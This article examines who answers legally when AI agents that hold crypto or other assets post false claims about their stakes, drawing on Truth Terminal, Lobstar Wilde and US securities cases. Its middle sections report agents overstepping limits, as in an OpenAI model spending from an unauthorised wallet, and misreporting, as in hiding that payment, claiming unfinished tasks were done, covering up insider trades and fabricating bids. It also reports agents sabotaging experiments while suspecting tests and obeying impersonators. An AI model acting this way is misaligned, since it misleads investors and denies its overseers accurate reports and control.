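# Who answers for false public statements by AI agents in markets

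## AI agents that hold assets and speak in public

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and takes actions, such as posting or trading, without a person approving each step. Some AI agents have both a social network account and a wallet or trading account, and post about assets they hold. People buy and sell partly based on those posts. If a post is false, or omits that somebody profits when readers believe it, readers may lose money, and courts and regulators then have to decide which person or company answers for it.

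The best-known example is Truth Terminal, an account on X that Andy Ayrey opened in June 2024. Ayrey is an artist and web designer who lives in rural New Zealand, according to Helm of The Information. According to Agnew's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he further trained Meta's open model Llama on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The account posted jokes and musings, many of them about "goatse", an obscene image from the early internet. It also asked for money, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* dates the payment to 9 July 2024. According to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*, Andreessen later called it an unconditional research grant to the bot and its creator, and said publicly that he owned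 none of the token that followed.

That token was Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, a memecoin, which is a crypto token with no business behind it and a price that depends on attention. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates its launch to 10 October 2024, through Pump.fun, a site for creating tokens. Neither Ayrey nor his bot created it. Traders who already held the token got the bot to discuss it, and the bot's account posted "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana" (Solana is the blockchain that carries it). Squiffs' *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* reports that the token's total market value rose from $4,000 at launch to $19 million. It reached $300 million within the week. Besides the endorsement, a viral post by an unrelated account contributed to the surge, according to DL News. Many readers took that post to mean that an AI had created its own coin.

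Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* describes how fans got a wallet address from the chatbot Truth Terminal and sent nearly two million GOAT tokens to it. Less than two weeks later, the token's market value had passed $800 million. By then the account was promoting an asset held in a wallet under its own name.

On 20 October the account misspelled "groups" as "grouops". Holders decided that a person must be typing the posts, and sold. GOAT fell nearly 60%, to $0.21, and had recovered to $0.39 when The Defiant published *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. BeInCrypto reports a slightly smaller swing, from $0.40 to $0.20 and back to $0.33 after Ayrey explained that language models imitate the messy text they are trained on. The selling erased more than $150 million of market value, although the misspelled post contained nothing about GOAT's price or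 its owners.

Ayrey responded by disclosing that he held 1.25 million GOAT, then worth about $490,000. He said other people had given him the tokens and he had made no trades since the hype began. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports his reason as knowing too much about how the bot worked to trade fairly. He also said that he managed the bot's wallet and planned to move it to a legal entity, and that the bot "writes all of its own tweets".

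That last statement is probably true, but it doesn't settle how independent the account was, because Ayrey had a large say in which of the model's words the public saw. He told Agnew that he would "select branches", meaning that he picked among the many ways a language model can continue the same text and worked onward from the continuations he liked. According to Daily Dot, he had the log-ins for the X account and watched it in real time, but did not post to it himself. He deleted two posts, both showing the goatse picture. He later built a filter to cut down the bot's exchanges about crypto, and he mentioned to Pirate Wires "some of the stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet".

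### How a posting and trading agent works

Truth Terminal spoke in public, but as of late October 2024 it could not sign transactions, Blockworks noted, so a person had to sign any sale from the wallet. Traders imagined that it did both. Later AI agents do, and most have the same five parts.

An agent's model produces text only when a program calls it. A loop in the program makes these calls on a schedule. The model retains nothing between calls, so memory files carry information from one call to the next. Login credentials for a social media account let the program publish what the model writes, and a wallet key or exchange account lets the program move money.

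OpenClaw is a program for running such agents. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent about every 30 minutes. OpenClaw then builds a prompt from plain text files. It automatically includes AGENTS.md, which contains instructions for the model to read SOUL.md, MEMORY.md and daily logs. The model then chooses an action and calls a tool to carry it out. It can also rewrite its own notes, and an OpenClaw template lists reviewing and updating MEMORY.md among the tasks an agent may do without asking. After some weeks, the agent may therefore be posting from notes that no person has read, and an outdated note about a holding can end up in a public post without anyone checking it.

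A working example is terminator2-agent, which someone using the name marbinner built on Claude Opus 4.6. About every 20 minutes, scripts collect prices, check for sudden moves and get a second opinion from another model. Claude then decides whether to trade on Manifold, a prediction market where contracts pay out according to whether an event happens. Manifold uses play money, so the sums at risk are trivial. Claude also writes a diary entry and posts to X. The agent's web page shows its portfolio and describes the human contribution as "infrastructure and occasional direction".

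Other operators use real money. *Autonomous Wallet + Content Agent on Base/Telegram* (0xsonarbot, March 2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that holds dollar-backed tokens, spends them without approval and posts to a Telegram channel. Large exchanges have since begun offering agent trading to consumers. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) reports that since 11 June 2026 Coinbase customers have been able to open a separate account for an agent, set a spending limit, and let it trade from inside ChatGPT or Claude. Coinbase started with crypto and crypto derivatives and plans to add stocks, index funds and prediction markets. Robinhood had introduced trading agents days earlier, according to The Next Web's *Coinbase launches an AI agent that can trade crypto*. Connecting a social account to one of these agents takes little extra work, so running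 an agent that both trades and speaks in public no longer requires an inventor like Ayrey.

### Who might answer for a false post

Five kinds of person or company stand close enough to such a post that a plaintiff or regulator might pursue them.

- The operator sets the AI agent running, gives it accounts or funds, and can stop it. For Truth Terminal in 2024 that was Ayrey. Protos argued at the time that Ayrey, as the owner of the assets, had legal obligations over promotion and disclosure. This was a news outlet's opinion, and Protos cited no ruling for it. Protos also reported that he controlled the bot, changed its code and could end it at any moment, and those facts about control are well documented.
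- The developer made the underlying model or the software the agent runs on. Meta made Llama, and Ayrey's further training puts him partly in this role too. A developer like Meta ordinarily has no idea what tokens a particular bot holds.
- The platform is the site or exchange on which the agent posts or trades. X carried the endorsement and Pump.fun hosted the launch. On 24 October 2024 the exchange Binance began offering a GOAT futures contract with leverage of up to 75 times, as The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) reported.
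- The token issuer often gains most from an endorsement and can be the hardest to find. GOAT's creator was anonymous. So was the person who launched Fartcoin, another token that grew out of a chatbot's idea and that passed $1 billion in market value, according to Fortune (2024).
- Whoever pays for promotion may have a case to answer even if they never post a word. Strangers filled Truth Terminal's wallet with more than 300 different tokens, which Blockworks compared to renting space on a billboard. Andreessen fits this description badly: his grant came three months before GOAT existed.

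Some of the people who make money from a post fall outside all five groups. In late 2024, Truth Terminal replied to a wallet offer from Coinbase's chief executive with an odd question about "Russell". Minutes earlier, someone had bought a large amount of a small token named $RUSSELL, which they then sold as the price jumped after the reply. Protos' *Did 'AI' Truth Terminal just pump and dump a coin named $RUSSELL?* did not identify the buyer. The timing is consistent with either advance knowledge of the post or luck.

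### Holdings, payments and prospects

A stake is anything a speaker holds, is paid or stands to gain that could bias what it says. An AI agent can make three different claims about its stake, and people check them in different ways. An invented example of each:

- What I hold: "My wallet contains 1.9 million GOAT."
- What I am paid: "Nobody paid me to mention this token."
- What I stand to gain: "I earn nothing when other people trade this token."

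The claim about holdings is the easiest to test. Blockchains are public, so anyone who knows the wallet's address can count the tokens. A claim about payment is harder to test because the blockchain records a transfer but not its purpose. Tokens that a stranger sent unasked look the same as tokens sent under a deal.

An AI agent can stand to gain from promoting a token even if it holds none and nobody pays it for a particular post. In February 2026 a programmer named Pash gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account and $50,000 in crypto, with instructions to turn it into $1 million. Strangers then created a token of the same name and directed its fees to the bot's wallet, according to ForkLog. They also gave the bot 5% of the supply. The bot soon sent all of those tokens, worth about $250,000, to a user who had posted a story about a sick uncle. After that, an accurate statement of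 the bot's holdings would have shown none of the token, but its wallet still stood to receive fees when people traded it.

When an AI agent discloses what "I" hold, the disclosure may leave out the holdings of the person behind it. Truth Terminal's wallet held about 1.9 million GOAT, and Ayrey, who managed the wallet, separately held 1.25 million. A post listing only the bot's wallet would have been accurate but would have omitted Ayrey's tokens. Readers need both numbers to judge whether a recommendation is biased, and Ayrey's holding arguably matters more, since he could spend his tokens and a chatbot has no use for money.

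### The legal terms and the enforcers

Lawyers would call a post denying that the wallet held GOAT a misstatement, meaning a false claim of fact. An omission is a failure to mention a fact. Under US securities law, silence alone is usually not fraud unless the speaker has a disclosure duty, a legal obligation to reveal a fact without being asked. A half-truth is literally true but misleads because of what it leaves out.

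In each case the fact must be material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it in deciding whether to trade. The typo episode is decent evidence that GOAT's actual buyers cared who controlled the account. It doesn't prove materiality, because the legal test is based on a reasonable investor, and those buyers may have overreacted.

Securities fraud also requires scienter, which means intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. This requirement is hard to apply when a model wrote the post without its operator's knowledge.

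Agency law defines a legal agent as a person who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. An AI agent is not a person, so it does not meet this definition. Agency law also includes vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if the first party was not at fault, as when an employer pays for a crash that its delivery driver caused on the job.

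Several bodies can bring a case in the United States, each with its own territory.

| Who brings the case | What they cover |
|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Fraud and undisclosed paid promotion involving securities |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Futures and other derivatives, and fraud in sales of commodities |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Deceptive business practices, including endorsements that hide a payment |
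| State attorneys general | State consumer-protection law and, in some states, securities law |
| Private plaintiffs | Their own losses, under securities law, state law or the common law of fraud |

The proof required depends on who brings the case. The FTC can act against a deceptive practice without showing that anyone meant to deceive, but an investor suing for securities fraud must prove scienter and show that the falsehood caused the loss. The SEC has authority over a token like GOAT only if the token is a security, which is doubtful for most memecoins.

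An AI agent cannot itself be sued. A defendant has to be someone the law recognises as able to hold rights and owe duties, which means a human being or an organisation such as a company. An AI agent has no such status and holds no legal title to assets, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* points out, so a judgment against it would bind nobody and recover nothing. US law does allow some suits against property. The government can name seized money as the defendant in a forfeiture case, and could in principle do the same with the contents of a bot's wallet. Such a case would decide what happens to the property without making the software liable for what it posted.

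In January 2025 Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the wallets and intellectual property of his chatbot, Truth Terminal. He eventually wants the bot to become a "sovereign, independent entity", according to a translation published by Coinlive. Pirate Wires reports that human custodians help it enter contracts in the meantime. The foundation does not change the chatbot's own legal status, but if the foundation is a properly formed legal entity, a plaintiff can sue it, and it can use the assets in the wallets to pay.

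## How an agent comes to say something false about its own stake

An AI agent's false post about its stake can start with a bad record, an invented detail, a gap in a report, training that rewards persuasion, or a person using the agent's account. The cause matters for deciding who should answer, because it affects who could have prevented the falsehood. The evidence is uneven, with some from agents that had real money and followers and much from simulations.

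### Lost or stale records

Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave away its tokens in February 2026, was working from an incomplete record of how it came to own them. Its operator, Nik Pash, explained the failure in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. The agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the Lobstar token, sent it to someone begging in its replies on X, and posted a mocking comment. One morning Pash found that it had done nothing for six hours. Its history contained a tool call whose name exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit, and the provider rejected every request that included that history. OpenClaw, the program running the agent, normally prompts the model to save important facts to a file before it compresses a long conversation. This session crashed before any compression, so that save never happened. Pash opened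 a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations.

The agent recovered its routine from its files but not the state of its wallet, because no file recorded the tokens that strangers had given it. When a user with a sick uncle asked for 4 SOL (Solana's own currency, about $320), the agent bought about $300 worth of Lobstar tokens. It checked its balance only after the purchase, found 52 million tokens, assumed it had just bought them all, and sent them to the user.

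Published accounts disagree on the cause and the cost. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent about 52,439,000, worth roughly $250,000. The factor of 1,000 looks like a misplaced decimal point. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* attributes the transfer to a misread request and values it at $441,000, but an AI system wrote that summary. Pash's explanation is probably the right one, because he had the logs and it is unflattering to him, though it would make the factor of 1,000 a coincidence. The recipient reportedly raised only about $40,000 from the tokens because the market for them was thin.

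The agent made its error in a payment, but the same mistake could have led to a false post. If a reader had asked just before the transfer where the 52 million tokens came from, the agent would presumably have answered that it had bought them. Strangers had supplied nearly all of them, which would matter to anyone wondering whether the agent's enthusiasm for the token had been paid for. The agent's public explanation afterwards was also doubtful. According to ForkLog, it wrote that it had meant to send $4, whereas Pash puts the purchase at about $300. The agent may have confused dollars with SOL.

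Pash could have prevented this. He says he was running an older version of OpenClaw and that a newer one had apparently fixed the crash. A short script could have compared the wallet's balance before and after each purchase, and a cap on transfers would have stopped the payment whatever the model's notes contained. But the mistake also brought in money, because people mocking the agent traded the token and each trade paid a fee to the wallet. By the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000, which suggests that losses alone may not lead operators to keep better records.

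An agent sometimes posts something false even though a correct record exists. Manifold's *Will Anthropic release Claude 5 Opus* (2026) is a market created by CalibratedGhosts, an account that describes itself as three Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The market's description correctly gives the launch date of Opus 4.6 as 5 February 2026. In the comments, the same account wrote that Opus 4.6 had come out "later in 2025". Another of its comments gave the date as April 2025. A third got Opus 4.6 about right but said Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late January 2026, when it was released in September 2025. A user had to post the correct dates. Counting from the mistaken April 2025 date, the account calculated a 13-month cycle and predicted that the next flagship would come out between May and July 2026.

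A model's training data normally ends before its own release, so a wrong guess about the date is no surprise. These comments are worse because one of them opened with a claim to inside knowledge, which a reader could easily have given extra weight: "As Claude Opus 4.6 agents ourselves, we have some context". The operator could have fixed the problem with little effort by putting the market's description into every prompt, or by having the program look up dates before it posted.

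### Invention to fill a post

In the same month, an operator reported on three Opus 4.6 agents, probably the trio behind CalibratedGhosts, after running them on one server for about two weeks. The agents shared a Manifold account, and each had its own account on Moltbook, which *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes as a Reddit-style platform restricted to AI agents. They made things up on Moltbook, and when the operator asked why, they said they had been exaggerating because they didn't have anything to write about yet.

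The answer is plausible, but it is weak evidence about what happened. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) warns against treating a reason that a model generates afterwards as the reason that operated at the time. The question becomes part of the model's input, and the model can produce a fitting explanation whether or not it is true. The operator's instructions are better evidence. The first agent had orders to maximise engagement on Moltbook, and all three were restarted at intervals by an automatic message with an instruction to keep going. Agents that must post on a schedule, even when they have no news, will probably make some things up. An agent that has to post about its portfolio every day is in the same position on days when it makes no trades.

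The agents also resolved Manifold markets wrongly, once declaring the answer YES too early. A resolution decides which bettors get paid, so a wrong one is a false statement that moves money immediately. The operator responded with written rules, including a ban on resolving markets and a limit of one comment an hour. The agents followed the rules for a while and then stopped. The operator told them to write the rules down and check the list, but eventually they stopped checking it. Here too the operator was the person who could have prevented the harm, by blocking the resolve command in software, which doesn't depend on what is in the model's memory.

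The agents' willingness to deceive also changed the longer they ran. When the operator asked them to pose as Moltbook's democratically elected government, an agent in a fresh session objected that this was dishonest, while one that had been running for a long time called the idea brilliant. Willingness could also fall over time. One agent planned to make 1,000 units of Manifold's play money in a week, partly by promoting the trio's own markets on Moltbook, because Manifold pays a market's creator a bonus for each new bettor. The plan didn't include telling readers about the bonus. After the program compressed the conversation, a new instance of the same model read the plan and refused to carry it out, calling it a coordinated scheme to manipulate the platform. Testing an agent for honesty on its first day therefore doesn't fully show how it will behave in its third week.

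### Omission from a report

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a crypto trading app and run its code on Sepolia, a practice copy of the Ethereum blockchain whose tokens are worth almost nothing. Running code there requires a fee, but the prompt supplied no funds or permission to spend any, and the model paid from a wallet it had no authority to use. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model considered in its logged reasoning whether it had permission and judged the spending acceptable, partly because the tokens had no cash value. The model finished the task and left the payment out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the payment on 25 September in an audit of earlier runs and disclosed it in October.

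The sum was trivial, but it took three months to notice, which is more worrying because an operator usually learns what an agent has done from the agent's own reports. If a trading agent drafts its public posts from those reports, anything omitted from the reports will also be missing from the posts, and an operator who reads both carefully still won't catch it.

OpenAI concluded that the model had substituted its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission. A model could make a disclosure incomplete in a similar way, by leaving out a holding because it looks too small to matter. It would then be substituting its own view of what is material for the reasonable investor's.

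OpenAI was both developer and operator here, so nobody else could have prevented the omission. It could have given the model a funded test wallet, or compared the report with the blockchain, since every transaction on Sepolia shows the address that paid for it. Afterwards, OpenAI kept models off the internet in similar tests and widened its monitoring, including an immediate alert to security staff if a model goes online without permission.

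Agents also make false reports when they have nothing to hide. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a handful of OpenClaw agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. In several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of its machine showed otherwise. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email program to protect a secret, without confirming that the secret was gone. Agents also reported deleting confidential information that remained accessible. A trading agent could similarly post that it had sold a token when the sale had failed. Anyone who traded because of that post would be misled about the agent's stake, even though nobody intended to mislead them.

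### Reward for persuasion

A developer or operator can train a model towards false claims without asking for them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience, and instructed them to stay truthful throughout. In the sales task, the model read a real Amazon product description and wrote two competing pitches. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personas, who each commented on the pitches and picked one. El and Zou used two training methods. The simpler one trained the model on the winning pitches. The other, which they call text feedback, also trained it to predict the customers' comments. A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the new pitches for misrepresentation.

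The headline result is a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The simpler method produced the 6.3% sales gain, meaning the trained model won about 56% of contests against its untrained self. Misrepresentation rose by only 5.7% under that method, compared with 14.0% under text feedback, which produced a slightly smaller sales gain of 5.9%. Misrepresentation was also rare, rising under text feedback from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three extra pitches in a thousand. One pitch described a watch case as having a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description never mentioned.

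Qwen's results don't fit very well with the idea of a bargain, in which a model misrepresents more and sells more. Under the simpler method, its misrepresentation rate rose by 57%, from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its sales hardly changed. In a separate task, writing social media posts about news events, training with text feedback nearly tripled Qwen's rate of disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8%, but cut Llama's from 7.8% to 5.5%. Both models gained engagement. Training on audience approval therefore often increased falsehood, but not reliably, and more falsehood did not always mean more persuasion. Training did make Llama's pitches more persuasive to people, who chose the pitches written after training with text feedback over the earlier ones in 520 of 925 comparisons.

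The people who choose the reward, usually the developer or an operator who does further training, are the ones who could prevent this, by penalising false claims as well as rewarding sales. An operator who merely keeps the prompts that bring in the most followers applies a weaker version of the same pressure. So does anyone who picks a chatbot's posts by hand for their effect, as Ayrey may have done with Truth Terminal.

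### Simulated traders and shopkeepers

A model can also come under pressure from the goal in its instructions, without any retraining. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated stock market. According to Shkolnikov, the model received an insider tip, traded on it, and then avoided mentioning the tip in its report to a fictional manager. The prompt contained no instruction to lie. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the test now matters mainly because later researchers have reused it.

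Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, reran the experiment on seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the decision and wrote the report. They also varied the instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and the kind of pressure on the firm. Single agents made the illegal trade in 35.4% of runs and teams in 68.2%. After making the trade, agents in both settings hid or misstated the basis for it in their reports about 91% of the time, and almost every agent that had misled the manager continued to do so when questioned directly.

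The 91% matters more for disclosure. Working in a team made the bad trade more likely but hardly affected the cover-up, which nearly always followed. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to newer models. The study does show that developers can reduce the behaviour. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, and then had a smaller honesty-trained model correct the larger ones. Among teams, the share of all runs with a sustained cover-up fell from 62% to 15%.

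Some newer models have also misbehaved in simulated businesses. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), models run coffee roasters, and one test gave two of them a revenue target of $20,000. On the first day, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell each other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram. Each would have booked $30,000 in revenue and ended up with as much coffee as before. When GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, the trades went ahead. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted the proposal in most runs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did, although it had the same target. Whether such a trade goes ahead therefore depends on both the operator's choice of model and the model on the other side of the deal.

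Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with the testing company Andon Labs to put 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, in charge of a simulated vending machine business for a year. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes the results. The agents were told to maximise profit, with no instructions encouraging or forbidding misconduct. Agents invented company policies to avoid giving refunds and fixed prices with competitors. The experimenters also charged them for the text they generated, so thinking cost money, and some agents began to dismiss refund requests without reading them. An operator could easily cause a false statement by accident in the same way, because an agent on a tight budget may post about its wallet without checking it first. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending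 Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that a later model, Claude Opus 5, had set a record on Andon's vending test while fabricating supplier bids.

How much any of this shows about deployed agents is debatable. Soltes calls the misconduct deliberate, but Shkolnikov would say that the behaviour alone can't establish that. In Shkolnikov's thought experiment, one coin flip determines whether a program trades on inside information and another determines whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time the program will trade and deny it, which looks like deceit, although nothing in the program selects the denial because it misleads anyone. On this view, Apollo's experiment shows that GPT-4 could continue a story about a dishonest trader when the prompt supplied the role and the pressure. This is a good objection to inferring intent, but a manager who receives the false report or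 an investor who reads a false post can be misled either way.

The rates in these tests are a poor guide to the real world for other reasons. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that they searched for scenarios in which models would fail and adjusted the details to particular models. They ran each scenario only 20 times per model. Some models also suspected they were being tested. In a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and in 12 of the 20 it wrote that it might be in a test. Nobody knows whether it would do the same in a real laboratory. The tests can also understate real-world rates, because short tests miss the kind of drift that the Manifold trio showed over two weeks.

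A simulation can show that a model is capable of making a false report without instructions to do so. An operator who gives such a model a profit target and a public account can't reasonably call a false report unimaginable, though a court may or may not find the operator at fault.

### A human behind the post

Some false statements by AI agents are mostly the work of a person. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company. Marcus has the agent tell investors that $180,000 is available to distribute, although the company's accounts hold about $217,000. When an investor asks why the figure is so low, Marcus tells the agent to draft a reply and "keep it short, friendly, don't get into the weeds". GPT-5.5 had already read a file listing a $35,000 transfer to Marcus personally, but its draft attributed the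 gap to closing costs and reserves and did not mention the transfer. It also removed the transfer from the file when Marcus asked. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite board minutes to show that the board had approved the transfer.

Marcus never told the agent to lie to the investor. He asked for a short, friendly reply, and the omission followed. In other runs of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice or warned the investors without telling Marcus. A determined operator could therefore keep trying until a run produced the result they wanted. Marcus was best placed to prevent the false statement, but he wanted it made. The developer was next best placed, since a model that consistently refused would have left Marcus to write the letter himself.

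Experiments with real people suggest that Marcus is not unusual. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, who were significantly more likely to cheat when they could hand the task to an AI than when they had to act themselves. The effect was strongest where the interface let them set a general goal without spelling out the cheating. "Grow the account and make the token succeed" is that kind of goal, and it lets an operator keep a clear conscience. The research article, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), also compares language models with human helpers. The models were far more likely to carry out fully unethical instructions, and specific prohibitions reduced this but usually did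 not eliminate it.

Even agents that look independent take a lot of direction. Shapira and colleagues found that people initiated most of their agents' actions, and that the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. The operator of the Manifold trio noticed that casually saying "you could, for example, do X" reliably led the agents to do X. An operator who remarks to an agent that its token deserves more attention may get a promotional post an hour later, and can truthfully say they never ordered one.

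The person behind a post may also be an intruder. Someone who steals the login to an agent's social media account can publish under its name without involving the model. An intruder can also pose as the agent's owner and give it orders. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some could be fooled by people impersonating their owners, because a displayed name does not prove identity. They resisted other attempts, including a malicious instruction broadcast to several agents and a request to help forge emails. The operator can prevent most of this by having the agent accept orders only through a channel that verifies the sender, and by keeping the ability to post about holdings separate from the chat that strangers can reach.

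A false post can look the same whether someone stole the agent's login, the operator steered the model, or the model made the claim up. Readers are bad at guessing which happened; holders of the GOAT token, for example, mistook a typo for proof that a human was typing. The agent's logs can usually show the source. If a post matches a model output, an investigator can trace it through the prompt to whoever wrote the instruction; otherwise, it came from somewhere else. But the operator normally keeps those logs on its own server and can delete them.

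## When a speaker in a securities market must reveal a stake

Under US law, someone who owns shares in a company can usually praise it in public without disclosing them, but denying that they own the shares may be fraud. The exceptions, where a speaker must disclose a stake, depend mostly on who is speaking and who has paid them. These rules apply to memecoins only if they count as securities, which is doubtful.

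### Silence and half-truths

In the 1970s Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York printer that produced takeover documents. The documents disguised the names of the target companies, but he worked them out, bought shares and made about $30,000 when the bids became public. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that he had no duty to tell the people who sold him the shares what he knew, because he had no relationship of trust with them. Prosecutors today would charge him with misusing his employer's information, a theory the Court accepted in 1997. The operator of an AI agent normally has no relationship of trust with the agent's followers either, and owes them no disclosure merely because they read the agent's posts.

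But the operator may not mislead them. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, is the main US prohibition on securities fraud. Parts (a) and (c) cover fraudulent schemes and courses of business, and part (b) covers statements. Under part (b), no one may, in connection with a purchase or sale of securities, misstate a material fact or omit one if the omission makes their other statements misleading. The ban on misleading omissions is called the half-truth rule. Part (b) applies to a hobbyist running a bot at home as well as to a bank, but a claim also requires scienter.

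In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy, high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency decided to cap the sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public filings. In February 2018 it reported a drop in its storage business, and its shares fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that an SEC regulation required companies to disclose such known trends, so leaving out the cap was fraud. The Court unanimously disagreed. An omission violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the speaker did say misleading, even if another regulation required the disclosure. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert.

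An agent that praises a company's shares without mentioning its own holdings has made a pure omission. If it posts "I hold a little of this" when the shares make up nine-tenths of its account, it has told a half-truth. An agent that truthfully says its account holds none of the shares may also be telling a half-truth if its operator holds them elsewhere, because readers will probably conclude that nobody behind the agent owns any.

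*Macquarie* therefore gives operators a perverse incentive to instruct an agent never to mention its holdings, since silence mostly avoids the risk that the agent will misstate them or describe them incompletely. Silence is not a complete protection, however, because the Court declined to decide whether a pure omission can violate parts (a) and (c) of the rule, and the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure regulations directly.

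### Paid promotion

Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 applies to anyone who publishes a description of a security in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer. They must disclose the payment and its amount, whether they have received it or only expect to. Failing to do so is an offence even if everything in the description is true.

The SEC's *Actor Steven Seagal Charged With Unlawfully Touting Digital Asset Offering* (2020) describes how the actor broke this rule in promoting Bitcoiin2Gen, a crypto token. Social media posts urged the public not to "miss out" on the token sale, and a press release called him the token's brand ambassador. He did not reveal that the promoters had promised him $250,000 in cash and $750,000 worth of tokens. He had to disclose that promise even though he received only $157,000. Seagal settled without admitting or denying the findings.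 He gave up the $157,000 plus interest, paid a penalty of the same size, and agreed not to promote any security for three years.

If Seagal had instead bought $750,000 of the tokens with his own money and written identical posts, he would have had much the same reason to want the price to rise, but section 17(b) would not have required him to mention it. The section covers payment, so it applies to a holding only if the tokens were the payment. An agent may therefore have to reveal tokens it received as payment but not tokens it bought.

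Section 17(b) also requires that the payment come from an issuer, underwriter or dealer, so it ordinarily doesn't apply to a hedge fund that has bet on a price and pays an agent to talk about it. If the token that strangers gave Lobstar Wilde were a security and those strangers its issuer, a regulator would still have to show that the bot posted in return for the gift, and nobody seems to have made such a deal. The trading fees are a bigger problem for the operator, because they grew with the trading that the bot's posts attracted.

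### Scalping and the publisher's exclusion

Scalping means buying an asset, recommending it, and selling it when the price rises, without revealing the plan. The leading case, *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), involved an investment adviser that mailed a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960, it bought shares shortly before recommending them and sold them at a profit after the price rose. The Supreme Court held that the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 let the SEC get a court order forcing the firm to disclose the practice, without proving that the firm meant to hurt its clients or that the recommendations were bad. An adviser who profits from the price jump after a recommendation has a reason to recommend whatever will jump, and clients are entitled to take that into account.

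An agent with a trading account and an audience can complete this cycle in minutes. But the Advisers Act covers only those in the business of giving securities advice for compensation, and Congress excluded publishers of genuine financial publications "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court read this exclusion broadly. Christopher Lowe had lost his registration as an adviser after criminal convictions, including one for taking a client's money, but kept selling investment newsletters. The Court let him continue because the newsletters gave every subscriber the same impersonal commentary and he had not timed them to market events.

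An agent that posts general market commentary to all its followers probably qualifies for the same exclusion, though it needs the exclusion only if someone pays for its advice. It could lose the exclusion by answering individual followers' questions about their own money or by promoting what it owns. The Court contrasted disinterested commentary with a tout's promotional material, and noted that there was no suggestion that Lowe's newsletters promoted securities in which he had an interest. An agent like Truth Terminal, which repeatedly posted about a token in its own wallet, looks more like a tout. The exclusion removes only the duties of an adviser, and Rule 10b-5 still applies to publishers.

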